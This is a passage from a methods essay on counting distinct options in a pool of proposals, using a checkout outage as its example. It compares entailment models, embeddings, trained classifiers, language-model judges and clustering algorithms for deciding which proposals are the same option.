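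The table also shows why the 10% proposal is hard to place. It is in a different column from closing the checkout, the other variant of LIMIT. The two share only a purpose, which is to reduce the number of customers who run into the fault. A grader who follows the columns strictly would separate them, but grouping them by purpose is also defensible.

### Rules for choosing the level

A tree or table shows the possible levels, but the grader still has to pick one. The main rule is to treat variants as separate options when they differ in value, risk or reversibility by enough to change the choice.

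The tree for the penniless Canadian student breaks this rule in several places. Its branch for loans includes both a bank and a loan shark, though a sensible person might accept one and refuse the other. Another branch groups questionable and illegal ways of getting money, including "Get a job anyway" and "Assassinate relatives". Scoring by branch therefore gives a person who thought of working without permission the same credit as one who thought of murder. That may not matter for measuring the range of students' ideas, but it would make little sense for assessing a decision.

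Judging whether two variants differ enough to change the choice seems to require a forecast, and graders may disagree about forecasts. They can reduce this disagreement by asking whether a reasonable person, knowing what the agent knew, could have chosen one variant and rejected the other. This test requires a range of plausible forecasts rather than a single correct one, and the answer doesn't depend on how things turned out.

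Under the second rule, which limits the first, variants count as one option if the agent can commit first and settle the difference later without losing anything by waiting. In the graduate students' tree, one twig is to pay for more than one conference trip per student and another is to get a van for the trips. A department that decides to support conference travel can think about the van later. Without this rule, almost any practical detail could become a new option.

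The third rule is to keep the tree, so that anyone can recover the counts at both levels. The grader stores each proposal's original text, variant and strategy in separate columns. For the checkout, the columns contain 20 different texts, 11 variants and 6 strategies.

This works only if the levels are nested, meaning that any two proposals in the same variant are also in the same strategy. A grader who sorts the proposals from scratch for each level can easily break the nesting. For example, "Redeploy the last version that worked" might go with the rollbacks on the first pass, but under REPAIR on the second because it gets the checkout working again. The rollback variant would then be split between UNDO and REPAIR. The grader can prevent this by sorting proposals into variants first, then sorting whole variants into strategies.

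The tree also has a place for vague proposals. If someone had written "Undo the change", the grader could attach it to UNDO without assigning it to a variant. There would be 21 proposals but still 11 variants and 6 strategies. Engelmann and Gettys instead made such proposals twigs. "Motivate students" is on the limb "Motivate students and faculty", and "Increase funding" is on the branch "Increase departmental funding". Their 180 twigs therefore include some that are no more specific than the headings above them.

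### Applying the rules to UNDO

Whether to count the rollback, the feature switch and the payment revert as three options or one depends first on whether their differences could change the agent's choice.

In the earlier example of the rollback and the feature switch, 48 checkouts fail every hour, the rollback takes 10 minutes and the switch takes one. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the feature is causing the failures. If the agent tries the switch and the feature isn't the cause, the agent notices after about 10 minutes and rolls back, so about 16 checkouts fail in total. Suppose also that a fix will be ready in four hours, when the whole release can go live again.

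If the rest of the release is worth nothing to the shop, the agent only has to compare failed checkouts. The rollback leads to 8. The switch leads to 1 if it works and 16 if it doesn't, for an average of 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 16 = 10, so the rollback is slightly better.

Now suppose the release also contains a better search page that brings in 20 extra orders an hour. Removing it for four hours loses about 80 orders. If each failed checkout is also a lost order, the comparison changes:

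| | Rest of the release worth nothing | Rest of the release worth 20 orders an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Roll back | 8 lost orders | 88 lost orders |
| Switch the feature off first | 10 lost orders | 58 lost orders |

The rollback and the feature switch should be separate options because the better choice between them depends on what else is in the release. Reverting only the payment change should be a third option, because engineers would have to assemble a version of the site that nobody has run before, and it could fail in new ways. So for a grader assessing the agent's decision, UNDO has three variants.

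The five rollback proposals can stay in one group. If one of them had added "one server at a time", it would still belong with the others, as long as the agent could choose the order of the servers after deciding to roll back.

The rules conflict on whether restoring the database makes a rollback a separate option. Restoring yesterday's database along with yesterday's build would delete this morning's orders. With 600 attempted checkouts an hour and 8% failing, that is 552 orders an hour, or 1,656 after three hours. This large and perhaps irreversible loss is a reason to split "roll back and keep today's data" from "roll back and restore the database". But the agent could roll back first and decide about the database afterwards, which is a reason to merge them.

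To resolve the conflict, the grader can ask whether the answer might make the agent regret committing to a rollback. It won't if yesterday's build runs on today's database, because any competent engineer would then keep the orders. The rollback can remain one option in that case. But if the release changed the database format so that the old build works only with the old data, rolling back would lose far more orders than it saves, and the agent would do better to try the feature switch. The agent needs to know this before it commits, so the grader should split the rollback into separate options.

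None of the five rollback proposals mentions the database. If the grader learns that the format had changed, those proposals are too vague to assign to either version of the rollback. The grader can leave all five under "roll back the release" and add the two versions below it as a finer level. The pool still has 11 variants and 6 strategies.

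## Comparing two proposals: entailment, embeddings and model judges

Once the grader has a written definition and a level, the grader applies them to pairs of proposals. The 20 checkout proposals make 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs. In 16 of these, including the ten pairs among the five rollbacks, both proposals belong to the same variant. In the other 174, they belong to different variants. A person could compare 190 pairs by hand, but a pool of 1,000 proposals makes 499,500 pairs, so software has to do most of the comparisons.

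### Entailment

An entailment model is a fairly small language model that reads two texts and labels the pair "entailment" if the first implies the second, "contradiction" if the first rules the second out, and "neutral" if it does neither. The grader runs the model on each pair once in each direction.

This way of comparing texts became popular through research on detecting when language models make things up. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, trace it to a 2023 paper by Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, who asked a model the same question several times and grouped the answers by meaning. If the answers fall into many groups, the model is probably unsure. Kuhn and his co-authors measured the spread with semantic entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is the probability that the model gives an answer from a particular group, calculated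 from the probabilities the model assigned to its own answers. Farquhar and colleagues, in a 2024 paper in *Nature*, added a version for models that don't reveal those probabilities, in which p is the share of answers in each group. In that version, ten answers give an entropy of 0 if they all fall into one group and 0.69 if they fall into two groups of five. So if five answers read "Paris" and five read "It's Paris", wrongly putting them in separate groups makes a confident model look unsure.

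Kuhn and colleagues put two answers in the same group only if each entailed the other. Farquhar and colleagues prompted GPT-3.5 for the three labels (entailment, neutral or contradiction) instead of using an entailment model.

Proposals need some preparation first, because entailment holds between claims. "Roll back the release" is an instruction, which can't be true or false, so there is nothing to accept. An entailment model will still return a label for two instructions, but it isn't clear what the label means. The simplest fix is to turn each proposal into a statement about what the team should do:

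- "The team should roll back the release."
- "The team should roll back the release tonight, after warning customers."

Anyone who accepts the longer statement has to accept the shorter one. The reverse isn't true, because someone could want the rollback now and without a warning. The labels are entailment in one direction and neutral in the other. Under the strict rule, which requires entailment both ways, these are two options. They would be one option under a looser rule in common use, which requires entailment in only one direction, as long as neither direction is a contradiction.

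The strict rule gives the better answer here, but partly by luck. Waiting until tonight matters because 48 checkouts fail every hour, but the strict rule would also split two alternatives over a trivial detail, such as telling the support desk. An entailment model has no information about which details matter to the shop, so the strict rule splits on all of them and the looser rule ignores nearly all of them.

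The looser rule also isn't transitive. Suppose one proposal is to undo at least part of the release. "Roll back the whole release" and "revert only the payment change" both entail it, so each matches it, but they don't match each other. A vague proposal can therefore link options that are clearly different.

The word "should" causes a small problem. Someone might think that the team should warn customers and then roll back the release, but that it shouldn't roll back if it is going to forget the warning. This person accepts "the team should roll back after warning customers" but may well reject "the team should roll back". Gustafsson's example is similar, since walking is a good idea for the walker only if he talks. Describing the action without "should" avoids the problem, because if the team rolls back the release tonight after warning customers, then it rolls back the release, whatever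 anyone thinks it should do.

The grader also has to supply shared facts, such as which build was live until this morning. Some researchers put the question in front of each answer before running the entailment model, and a grader can add a sentence of background the same way.

Even on simple material, entailment models merge some texts they shouldn't. *Anchor and Check* (2026), a paper on checking language models' answers against each other, used a small entailment model to group short answers to trivia and search-engine questions. In an audit of 200 merged pairs, 8% clearly should not have been merged. Agreement among the answers also predicted correctness slightly less well with entailment merging than when only identical texts were merged.

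### Embeddings

An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, usually several hundred of them, so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two lists a and b:

cosine(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries, and the denominator is the product of the two lists' lengths as vectors. The cosine is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The grader picks a cut-off, such as 0.9, and treats every pair above it as the same option.

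This is fast, because the model reads each text only once. The trouble is that closeness isn't sameness. The table shows how this can go wrong, using invented lists of three numbers:

| Text | Embedding | Cosine with "Roll back the release" |
|---|---|---|
| "Roll back the release" | (4, 3, 0) | 1.00 |
| "Don't roll back the release" | (4, 3, 1) | 0.98 |
| "Tell customers about the release" | (4, 2, 2) | 0.90 |
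| "Put yesterday's build back up" | (2, 4, 2) | 0.82 |

The only real match has the lowest score, so no cut-off gets all three pairs right. A cut-off of 0.95 merges the rollback with its opposite and misses the paraphrase. Lowering it to 0.8 catches the paraphrase but also merges the other two pairs.

Real embeddings aren't always this bad, but the errors have the same causes. Two texts about the release share a topic even if the actions they describe are different, and adding "not" reverses an instruction but changes only one word. Few engineers write "don't roll back", but they do write "revert only the payment change" and "revert everything except the payment change", which are opposite instructions in similar words. Zhang and colleagues write that older similarity measures, including embeddings, can exaggerate trivial differences in wording and overlook differences in meaning.

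*Examining Idea Screening Through Large Language Model-Based Similarity Detection* (Simic and Leible, 2026) presents a tool for finding duplicate suggestions at a university. The tool combines cosine similarity with a language model's classification and leaves the final decision to a person. In tests, it was substantially more reliable on long project proposals than on short idea submissions. Near-duplicates remained difficult and needed human oversight.

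Project proposals differ from ideas in length but also have a more regular structure, so the comparison doesn't show that length alone is responsible. The result is still a concern for the checkout pool, where most proposals are a single line and one unusual word can make up much of the content. Filling in the actor, object and time before comparing, as in the template based on Davidson's analysis, should help. But the grader has to fill in only what the context settles. If a language model adds plausible details to "Undo the change", the comparison will be between details that nobody proposed.

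### How the methods compare with a human grouping

McCabe and colleagues compared how entailment and embeddings group answers with how a person groups them. Their dataset, POTATO, has 131 questions that each have several correct answers, such as "Name a continent on Earth". GPT-4o-mini answered every question 100 times, and a human annotator sorted the answers into groups. The table covers the questions for which the annotator found more than one group.

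| Method | Pairwise agreement | Normalized mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Two-way entailment, labels from GPT-4o-mini | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Two-way entailment, labels from an entailment model | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| Embeddings, cosine of at least 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Embeddings, at least 0.925 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Embeddings, at least 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| Embeddings, at least 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.27 |

Pairwise agreement is the share of pairs that the method and the annotator both group together or both keep apart. Normalized mutual information measures how much knowing one grouping reduces uncertainty about the other. It is 1 if the groupings are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

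With a cut-off of 0.95, embeddings do about as well as entailment. Lowering the cut-off to 0.85 reduces the mutual information from 0.71 to 0.27. Some of that drop probably comes from the clustering method, which can chain close pairs together. But a grader without human labels to test the cut-off on could easily pick the wrong one. McCabe and colleagues also tried a related method that doesn't need a fixed distance, and it reached only 0.52.

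At 0.85, the embeddings still match the annotator's judgments on two pairs out of three. A method can therefore score respectably on pairs and still produce groups very different from the annotator's.

I would treat all these figures as optimistic for proposals, because an answer like "Africa" names one thing, and two people will rarely disagree about whether it is the same as "Europe". Only one person annotated the answers, so the table can't show how well two people would have agreed.

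### Classifiers trained on human judgments

A grader can train a model to imitate people's judgments of which answers are the same, instead of relying on a general idea of meaning. Zhang and colleagues did this for NoveltyBench, treating two answers as the same if they were functionally equivalent. They labelled 1,100 pairs of answers themselves. The answers came from various language models, and the requests included riddles, car recommendations and real users' questions to ChatGPT.

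They trained DeBERTa, a small language model often used as the basis for entailment models, on 1,000 of the pairs and kept 100 for testing. It outperformed word-overlap measures, as well as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini trained on the same labels.

The paper gives two figures for its accuracy, 79% in the main text and 71% in an appendix. Both come with an F1 score of 0.811. F1 combines the share of claimed matches that are right with the share of true matches that the classifier finds:

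F1 = 2 × correct matches / (2 × correct matches + all errors)

The accuracy is probably 79%, which means 21 errors on the 100 test pairs. If 45 of the correct judgments were matches, F1 is 90 / (90 + 21) = 0.811. With 29 errors, or 71% accuracy, no whole number of correct matches gives an F1 of 0.811.

That accuracy would be too low for the checkout pool, which has 16 matching pairs and 174 pairs that are really different. If the classifier were wrong about 21% of each group, it would find about 13 of the true matches but also report about 37 false ones. Nearly three quarters of the matches it reported would be false.

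Matches made up somewhere between 45% and 66% of the pairs in NoveltyBench's test set, which was much more balanced than a real pool. Most pairs in a real pool are different, so even a modest error rate on them can produce more false matches than true ones. This problem affects every method that compares pairs and gets worse as the number of options grows.

The classifier also reflects one group of researchers' view of what a user would benefit from seeing. An engineer choosing between a rollback and a feature switch has different needs from someone who wants a riddle. A grader with many similar decisions to assess could collect labels for them and train a new classifier, but for a single incident, sorting the proposals by hand would be less work.

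### Model judges

A model judge is a language model that is given two proposals and asked whether they match. It needs no training examples, and the grader can state the test in ordinary words.

Farquhar and colleagues use a very short prompt. They give a model the question and two possible answers, and ask it to choose one of the three labels to show whether the first answer "semantically entails" the second. Liao, Deng and Ren (2026) also prompt a model to judge entailment in *VISTA*, a method for auditing models that read images. They tell the judging model to go by the core meaning and ignore surface wording, and they count two answers as a match only if each entails the other.

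But if the grader has already written a definition of sameness, there's no need to ask about entailment at all. For the checkout, the prompt could consist of the definition written earlier, including its assumption about yesterday's build, and these instructions:

> An online shop put out a new release this morning, and the checkout now fails for 8% of customers. Here are two proposals for what the engineer on duty could do. Are they the same option under the definition above? Don't consider whether either proposal is a good idea. Answer "same", "different" or "unclear".

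The background matters more here than for trivia. On the POTATO questions, an entailment model given only the answers did roughly as well as a language model that was also given the question. But a model given only the proposals can't match "Put yesterday's build back up" with the rollback, because the link between them is a fact about the shop. Allowing the judge to answer "unclear" keeps it from forcing vague proposals into one of the other two categories.

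Small changes in a prompt can make the test stricter or looser, and if the prompt doesn't specify how strict to be, the strictness depends on the model. In *Functional Entropy*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) wrote two prompts for judging whether two pieces of code do the same thing. The one for Python and Java allows "minor variations in edge case handling". The one for SQL, a language for querying databases, requires the same result on every possible database.

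**Order.** Whether two proposals are the same can't depend on which comes first, but a language model's answer sometimes does. The grader can ask about each pair in both orders and send the pair to a person if the answers differ. Asking in both orders also matters for functional equivalence, because one proposal can add a benefit over the other without the reverse being true, so the two questions can have different correct answers.

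A judge can also change its answer when asked the same question again. Bouchard and colleagues reran their judge ten times on sets of 100 programming problems, shuffling the programs each time. One of their measures only compares each program with a fixed original, so the shuffling can't affect it. Its success at telling correct programs from incorrect ones still varied by 2 to 6 percentage points between runs. The grader should therefore store every answer the judge gives, along with the exact model and prompt. McCabe and colleagues couldn't rerun the original GPT-3.5 version of the method because OpenAI had retired the model, so they used GPT-4o-mini instead.

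Comparing every pair in a small pool costs very little. Bouchard and colleagues report that up to 55 comparisons, enough for every pair among 11 programs, cost between $0.006 and $0.05 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, depending on the length of the programs. At those rates, asking about all 190 checkout pairs in both orders would take 380 calls and cost between $0.04 and $0.35. Doing the same for 1,000 proposals would take almost a million calls and cost roughly $100 to $900.

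Asking the judge to sort the whole list of proposals at once takes fewer calls than comparing them in pairs. *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge* (2025) tested this on descriptions of errors in generated text and reports that it worked well for small sets and strong models but failed with weaker ones. The strong models also sometimes changed the level of detail. In a dataset about ordering pizza, a model merged the human annotator's groups "Wrong topping" and "Wrong variables" into "Entity Mislabeling". That merge can't be traced to a judgment about a particular pair, which is a good reason to keep pairwise comparisons when a grade depends on the result.

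### What happens with computer code

Trivia answers are an easy case, because a different answer usually contains a different name. Computer code is closer to a technical proposal, because you can't reliably tell from how similar two programs look whether they do the same thing. Bouchard and colleagues took 1,711 programming problems in Python, Java and SQL and had five language models write 11 programs for each problem. They grouped the programs first with an entailment model and then with a model judge.

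The entailment model was nearly useless because it put all 11 programs into one group for more than 80% of the Python and SQL problems. Entailment models learn from pairs of ordinary sentences, which don't teach them that changing one symbol can change what a program returns. The model judge, which had to decide whether two programs would give the same outputs for the same inputs, sorted the programs for each Python problem into anywhere from one to 11 groups.

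Bouchard and colleagues also call their test functional equivalence, but it differs from the one used in NoveltyBench. It compares what the programs do rather than whether a reader would benefit from seeing both, so it is closer to the act test.

More groups aren't necessarily better groups, so they checked the judge by running the programs. This is something a grader can't do with proposals, and it gives two useful error rates:

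| | Python | SQL |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of two or more whose members all gave the same result | 96% | 93–97% |
| Equivalent programs that the judge split off from the main group | 10–18% | 42–45% at most |

The judge rarely merged programs that behaved differently, but it often separated ones that behaved the same. The SQL figures are less reliable than the Python ones because the researchers knew only whether each SQL query passed or failed, and two queries can fail for different reasons. The rates of false splits are upper limits in both columns, because programs that agree on the test inputs may still differ on others.

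False splits make a model look less certain than it is, but they did little harm in that study, where Bouchard and colleagues still got a good ranking of correct and incorrect programs. They would do more harm when a grader counts options, because each false split can add an option that doesn't exist.

It is hard to say how far this carries over to proposals. "Revert only the payment change" is ordinary English, so an entailment model should handle it better than Python. Sorting by the model's labels may also lose useful information. When Bouchard and colleagues instead used its probability of contradiction as a score, it was well above chance at picking out correct Python programs. The judges were also inexpensive models from 2024 and 2025, and a current model would probably make fewer mistakes. I would still conclude from the study that a method's success on trivia doesn't guarantee success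 on texts in which a small change has a large effect.

### The 94% figure

Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) cite more favourable evidence for automatic grouping. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, they rely heavily on a model judge to group answers to factual questions, and they defend this by citing audits in which such judges were about 94% accurate. Most of the errors were long-winded refusals to answer that ended up in separate groups.

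They cite Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*. But Lamb and colleagues formed their groups with an entailment model, and the language model Claude 4.5 and human reviewers then checked the groups. The 94% is therefore evidence about entailment on short factual answers and doesn't measure model judges.

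It may not carry over to proposed actions under either method. Lamb and colleagues give the example of a question about whose servant Launcelot Gobbo is in a Shakespeare play. "Shylock" and "Shylock in Merchant of Venice" are the same answer, and "Jessica" is a different one. The extra words don't matter there, but they often do in a proposal. For example, adding "and restore yesterday's database" to "Roll back the release" could delete hundreds of orders.

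The typical errors would also differ. Engineers asked for ideas seldom write long refusals, so the most common mistake in the audit would rarely occur. More of the mistakes would instead involve scope, timing and conditions, which seldom appear in trivia answers.

Finally, high accuracy can mean very little if it is measured over pairs. A program that called every pair in the checkout pool different would be right on 174 of 190 pairs (92%), but it would report 20 options instead of 11.

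### Choosing a method

The choice of method should follow from the test of sameness:

| Test | Suitable method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | Two-way entailment between proposals rewritten as statements | Splits on details that don't matter |
| Same act | Model judge with the written definition and the shared facts | Can miss small differences in scope |
| Same consequences | A forecast for each proposal, then a comparison of the forecasts | Graders may disagree about the forecasts |
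| Functional equivalence | A classifier trained on readers' judgments, or a model judge that knows who the reader is | The answer changes with the reader |

For most decisions I would use the act test and a model judge. Embeddings aren't in the table because their closeness doesn't correspond to any of the four tests. But they take little compute, so they are useful as a first stage that discards pairs very unlikely to match. The judge then runs only on the rest.

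Filtering is unnecessary for 20 proposals, since the judge can compare every pair for a few cents. But suppose a pool has 1,000 proposals, each with ten true matches, for a total of 5,000 matching pairs. Suppose the filter keeps 50,000 of the 499,500 pairs, including 95% of the matching pairs, and the judge correctly identifies 95% of the matching pairs it receives but wrongly matches 1% of the different pairs.

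| | Pairs judged | True matches found | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge every pair | 499,500 | 4,750 | 4,945 |
| Filter first | 50,000 | about 4,510 | about 450 |

The filter cuts the cost by 90% and removes most of the false matches, but it also loses about 240 true ones. Without it, more than half of the judge's matches are wrong. The real benefit would be smaller, because the pairs that pass the filter are the most alike, and the judge will get more than 1% of those wrong.

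The filter should let doubtful pairs through, because the judge can reject a bad pair but can't recover one the filter has dropped. The filter is most likely to drop paraphrases with few words in common, such as "Roll back this morning's release" and "Put yesterday's build back up". To avoid this, the grader can rewrite the proposals in a standard form before filtering. It can also keep any pair that shares a column in the strategy table, even if the pair's cosine similarity is low.

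A good way to check what the filter misses is to pick 20 proposals at random and have the judge compare each of them with all the others, which takes about 20,000 comparisons. In this example, those 20 proposals have 200 true matches in total, and the filter will have discarded about ten of them. If it discarded many more than that, the cut-off is too strict. Checking a random sample of the discarded pairs would reveal much less, because only 250 of the 449,500 are true matches and a sample of 500 would most likely contain none.

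## From pairwise judgments to groups

A model judge considers one pair of proposals at a time, so its answers about different pairs can conflict. Suppose someone adds a vague proposal, B, to the checkout pool, and the grader asks about these three:

- A: "Roll back this morning's release."
- B: "Undo the change that broke payments."
- C: "Revert only the payment change."

The judge matches A with B because payments broke when the release went out. It matches B with C because the payment change is the likely cause. But it marks A and C as different because C leaves the rest of the release live. All three answers are defensible, although under the checkout definition the judge should have marked B as unclear.

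The simplest way to turn such answers into groups is greedy assignment. The grader takes the proposals one at a time and compares each with the first member of every existing group. A proposal joins the first group it matches, or starts a new one if it matches none. The result for A, B and C depends on which comes first:

| Order | What happens | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | B joins A, but C doesn't match A | {A, B}, {C} |
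| B, A, C | A and C both match B | {A, B, C} |
| C, B, A | B joins C, but A doesn't match C | {B, C}, {A} |

Some grouping methods don't depend on the order in which the alternatives are considered. Suppose A matches B and B matches C, but A doesn't match C. If the grader groups all alternatives connected by a chain of matches, the three count as one option. If every pair within a group has to match, they count as two, but the grader still has to decide whether B belongs with A or with C.

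### Six methods

Here n is the number of proposals and k is the number of groups.

| Method | Result for A, B and C | Error it favours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy assignment | One group or two | Depends on the order | At most n × k comparisons |
| Connected components | One group | False merges | All pairs, then almost nothing |
| Complete linkage | Two groups | False splits | All pairs |
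| Average linkage | Usually two groups | Neither strongly | All pairs |
| Cliques | Two overlapping sets | Counts some proposals twice | All pairs, then possibly a very long search |
| Correlation clustering | A tie | Neither | All pairs, then a slow search in large pools |

Greedy assignment is popular because it needs few comparisons. With 1,000 proposals and 100 options, it needs at most 100,000, while comparing every pair of proposals takes 499,500. *Propaganda AI* (2025), a study of how language models' answers diverge, uses it with two-way entailment and never changes an assignment once made. The paper justifies this by treating sameness of meaning as transitive, but its labels came from GPT-4o-mini, and a model's labels are not necessarily transitive.

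*Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) makes the same assumption but chooses the order deliberately, starting with the most probable answer. It represents each group by its most probable member. Several versions of a model estimate the probability of each match, and an answer joins a group only if every version's estimate is at least 50%. The method also builds a coarser grouping, which links groups if at least one version's estimate reaches 50%. A grader could do the same with several judges and report the two group counts as a range.

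Proposals don't come with probabilities, but the grader can take the most specific ones first and the vague ones last. A and C would then be in separate groups before the grader reached B, and B would stand out because it matches both.

It is less clear how much the order matters in practice. Bouchard and colleagues shuffled the programs, reran their judge and grouped the programs greedily. The uncertainty scores from different runs had correlations above 0.82 in all 12 combinations of measure, dataset and model, and above 0.94 in ten of them. This suggests that scores across 100 problems are fairly stable, but a grader assessing one decision has only one pool, and the number of groups in it could still change with the order.

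**Connected components** are the groups formed by linking every matching pair and following the links as far as they go. *HEDGE* (2025), a method for detecting when image-reading models make things up, uses them with two-way entailment, and so do Liao and colleagues in VISTA. Grouping this way rarely splits an option, because a proposal that misses one match can still connect through another, but a single false match can merge two whole groups.

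**Complete linkage** starts with every proposal on its own and repeatedly merges the two closest groups, measuring closeness by the worst-matching pair between them. A single missed match can therefore split an option. Suppose the judge misses 5% of true matches. The five rollback proposals make ten pairs, so the chance that the judge matches all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or 60%, and the rollback option splits the other 40% of the time. With greedy assignment, only the four comparisons with the first rollback proposal matter, so the chance of a split is 19%. With connected components, it is about 0.003%.

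**Average linkage** merges groups in the same way but uses the average match probability over all pairs between them. Suppose the judge gives a probability of 0.9 that A matches B, 0.6 that B matches C and 0.1 that A matches C, and the cut-off is 0.5. A and B merge first. The average between C and that group is (0.6 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.35, so C stays out. If the judge had given A and C a probability of 0.45, the average would have been 0.525 and C would have joined. Complete linkage would have kept C out in both cases.

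A **clique** is a set of proposals in which every pair matches. If A matches B and B matches C, but A doesn't match C, there are two cliques that can't be enlarged, {A, B} and {B, C}. Laura Kornish and Karl Ulrich used a clique count for pools of business ideas. But B is in both cliques, so they don't divide the proposals into separate groups, and the number of cliques can grow exponentially with the size of the pool. Still, a vague proposal can reasonably belong to more than one clique, so overlaps can help the grader find vague proposals.

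**Correlation clustering** looks for the grouping that contradicts the fewest pairwise judgments. For A, B and C, three groupings tie, with one contradicted judgment each: keeping all three together, separating only A, or separating only C.

One way to break the tie is to weight each judgment by twice the distance between its probability and 0.5. This gives weights of 0.8 for matching A with B, 0.2 for matching B with C, and 0.8 for separating A from C. The grouping {A, B}, {C} contradicts only the judgment that B matches C, which has weight 0.2, while putting all three together contradicts the judgment that A and C are different, which has weight 0.8.

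Ordinary optimization software can find the best grouping of 20 proposals, but no known method can do so quickly for every large pool. Greedy assignment is a reasonable substitute, because if the order is random, the expected number of disagreements is at most three times the minimum. A grader who has labels for all the pairs can run it in many random orders and keep the grouping with the fewest disagreements.

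### Why larger pools are harder

Twenty proposals make 190 pairs, but 290 proposals make 41,905. Suppose the 290 proposals belong to 29 options, with ten proposals each. Then 1,305 pairs match and 40,600 don't. A judge that wrongly matches 1% of the pairs that don't match produces about 406 false links.

The 29 options form 406 pairs, and there are 406 false links, so each pair of options has one false link on average. Grouping by connected components would almost certainly put all 290 proposals into a single group. Even an error rate of 0.1% would leave about 41 false links, and as few as 28 can join all 29 options.

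False matches cause fewer errors in greedy assignment, because each one misplaces a single proposal instead of merging two groups. If the judge misses no true matches, a proposal is compared with an average of about 14 wrong groups before it reaches the right one, so about 13% of proposals end up in the wrong place. There would still be roughly 29 groups. Correlation clustering would do better still, because merging two options over one false link would contradict 99 correct judgments.

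These calculations assume that the judge's errors are independent, which is optimistic. If the judge overlooks the word "only" in "Revert only the payment change", it will probably match that proposal with all five rollbacks. The wrong answers will then be consistent with each other, so every method in the table will merge the two variants.

If the judge wrongly matches two singletons (options that appear only once in the pool), such as "Take orders by phone" and "Close the checkout", no judgment about a third proposal will conflict with the match, and all six methods will group the two together. The checkout pool has six singletons, and the estimate of missing options depends heavily on that number, so a person should check every match between proposals that match nothing else.

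False links can also hide the differences researchers are looking for. For each question, Liao and colleagues pooled ten answers from each of six models, or 1,770 pairs, and looked for models whose answers fell into different groups from everyone else's. Chaining would merge those groups and make an unusual model look normal. Reviewers confirmed 137 of the 142 cases flagged, but that check couldn't show how many cases the method missed.

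### Joining any matching claim

The largest of the recent projects had far too many texts to compare every pair. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, measured how varied the claims of 27 language models are on 155 topics, from K-pop to nuclear weapons. They collected 1.7 million answers and used a language model to break them into 70 million separate claims. They then grouped the claims in four steps:

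1. For each new claim, an embedding model finds the six most similar earlier claims.
2. An entailment model checks whether the new claim and each of the six entail each other.
3. The new claim joins the group of its strongest match, or starts a new group if it has none.
4. At the end, a second method breaks up any group with more than 100 members.

The researchers chose six after a trial with 50,000 claims. When they checked the ten most similar claims for each one, 98.4% of the matches were among the first six. The whole project took about 744 million checks with a small entailment model. They estimate that using GPT-5 instead would have cost $44,640. Checking every pair within a topic in both directions would have taken about 32 trillion checks, assuming the claims were spread evenly over the topics.

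Because a claim can join a group by matching any one member, groups can chain. If the claims arrive in the order A, B, C, then B joins A, and C joins them because it matches B, although it doesn't match A. The result still depends on the order, because a new claim joins only one group and never merges two. If B comes last, A and C stay in separate groups. Of the six possible orders of A, B and C, four give one group and two give two.

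The fourth step is meant to repair large groups. It uses DBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense clusters of similar texts, so it again relies on embeddings, which handle negation poorly. Wright and colleagues give an example of two opposite claims about Claude Shannon that differ only in the word "not" and have a cosine similarity of 0.94. The step also applies only to groups of more than 100, so it would never be used on a pool of 20 proposals.

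To check the groups, a model judge rated how much samples of three to five claims had in common, on a scale of 1 to 5. It also looked for claims that belonged in a group but had been left out.

| | Average rating | Claims wrongly left out |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment, then DBSCAN on large groups | 4.17 | 13.8% |
| DBSCAN on embeddings alone | 3.48 | 0.4% |

Entailment gave cleaner groups than embeddings but left many more claims ungrouped. The comparison isn't quite fair to embeddings, because the researchers didn't fully tune that method. The rating is also lenient, since a group gets full marks if all its members share at least one piece of information. A group containing a rollback and a payment revert would get full marks, because both remove the new payment code.

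The 13.8% matters more for a reference set than it did for that study. Wright and colleagues used a diversity measure that accounts for how common each claim is, so a few extra singletons have a limited effect on it, whereas each one increases a plain count of options by one.

### A growing list of ideas

The second design comes from research on creativity, where a common test asks people for unusual uses of an everyday object. An idea counts as original if few other people have it, so researchers first have to group the different wordings of each idea. In *MUSESCORER*, Bangash, Veera and colleagues (2025) automated this grouping with a language model.

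MuseScorer keeps a list of groups called buckets. For each new idea, an embedding model retrieves the ten most similar buckets, and a model judge then decides whether the idea rephrases one of them. If so, the idea goes into that bucket. Otherwise, it starts a new bucket and becomes that bucket's description.

This method assigns ideas greedily, comparing each one only with a bucket's first member, so it can't form long chains. It depends on the order of the ideas, and a vague first idea describes the rest of its bucket poorly. In tests, the results were stable across three random orders and with five or 15 retrieved buckets instead of ten.

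Two earlier versions failed. In the first, the judge saw the whole list each time, which became unworkable beyond about 150 buckets. In the second, the model also searched and updated the list, which was unreliable, especially with smaller models.

Bangash and colleagues tested the system on 5,703 ideas from 109 people, or about 1,141 ideas for each of five objects. Two trained assistants had already sorted the ideas independently, one into an average of 400 buckets per object and the other into 231. The second assistant's buckets mostly combined whole buckets of the first, so much of the gap comes from how finely each assistant sorted.

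| | Agreement on buckets | Correlation of originality scores |
|---|---|---|
| The two assistants | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| MuseScorer and the first assistant | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| Best embedding-only method and the first assistant | 0.39 | 0.73 |

The middle column is again mutual information, this time adjusted for chance agreement. MuseScorer comes close to the agreement between the two people. It made between 255 and 465 buckets per object, depending on the model and prompt, while the embedding-only methods made between 588 and 838.

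MuseScorer's originality scores agreed better with the first assistant's than the second assistant's did, even though its buckets agreed less well. So scores can agree well even when the groups differ. A high correlation also doesn't mean that the scores are equal. MuseScorer's scores differed from the first assistant's by 1.42 points on average, in a range of about 4 to 10. This wouldn't matter much for ranking people, but it would if a grader had set a pass mark.

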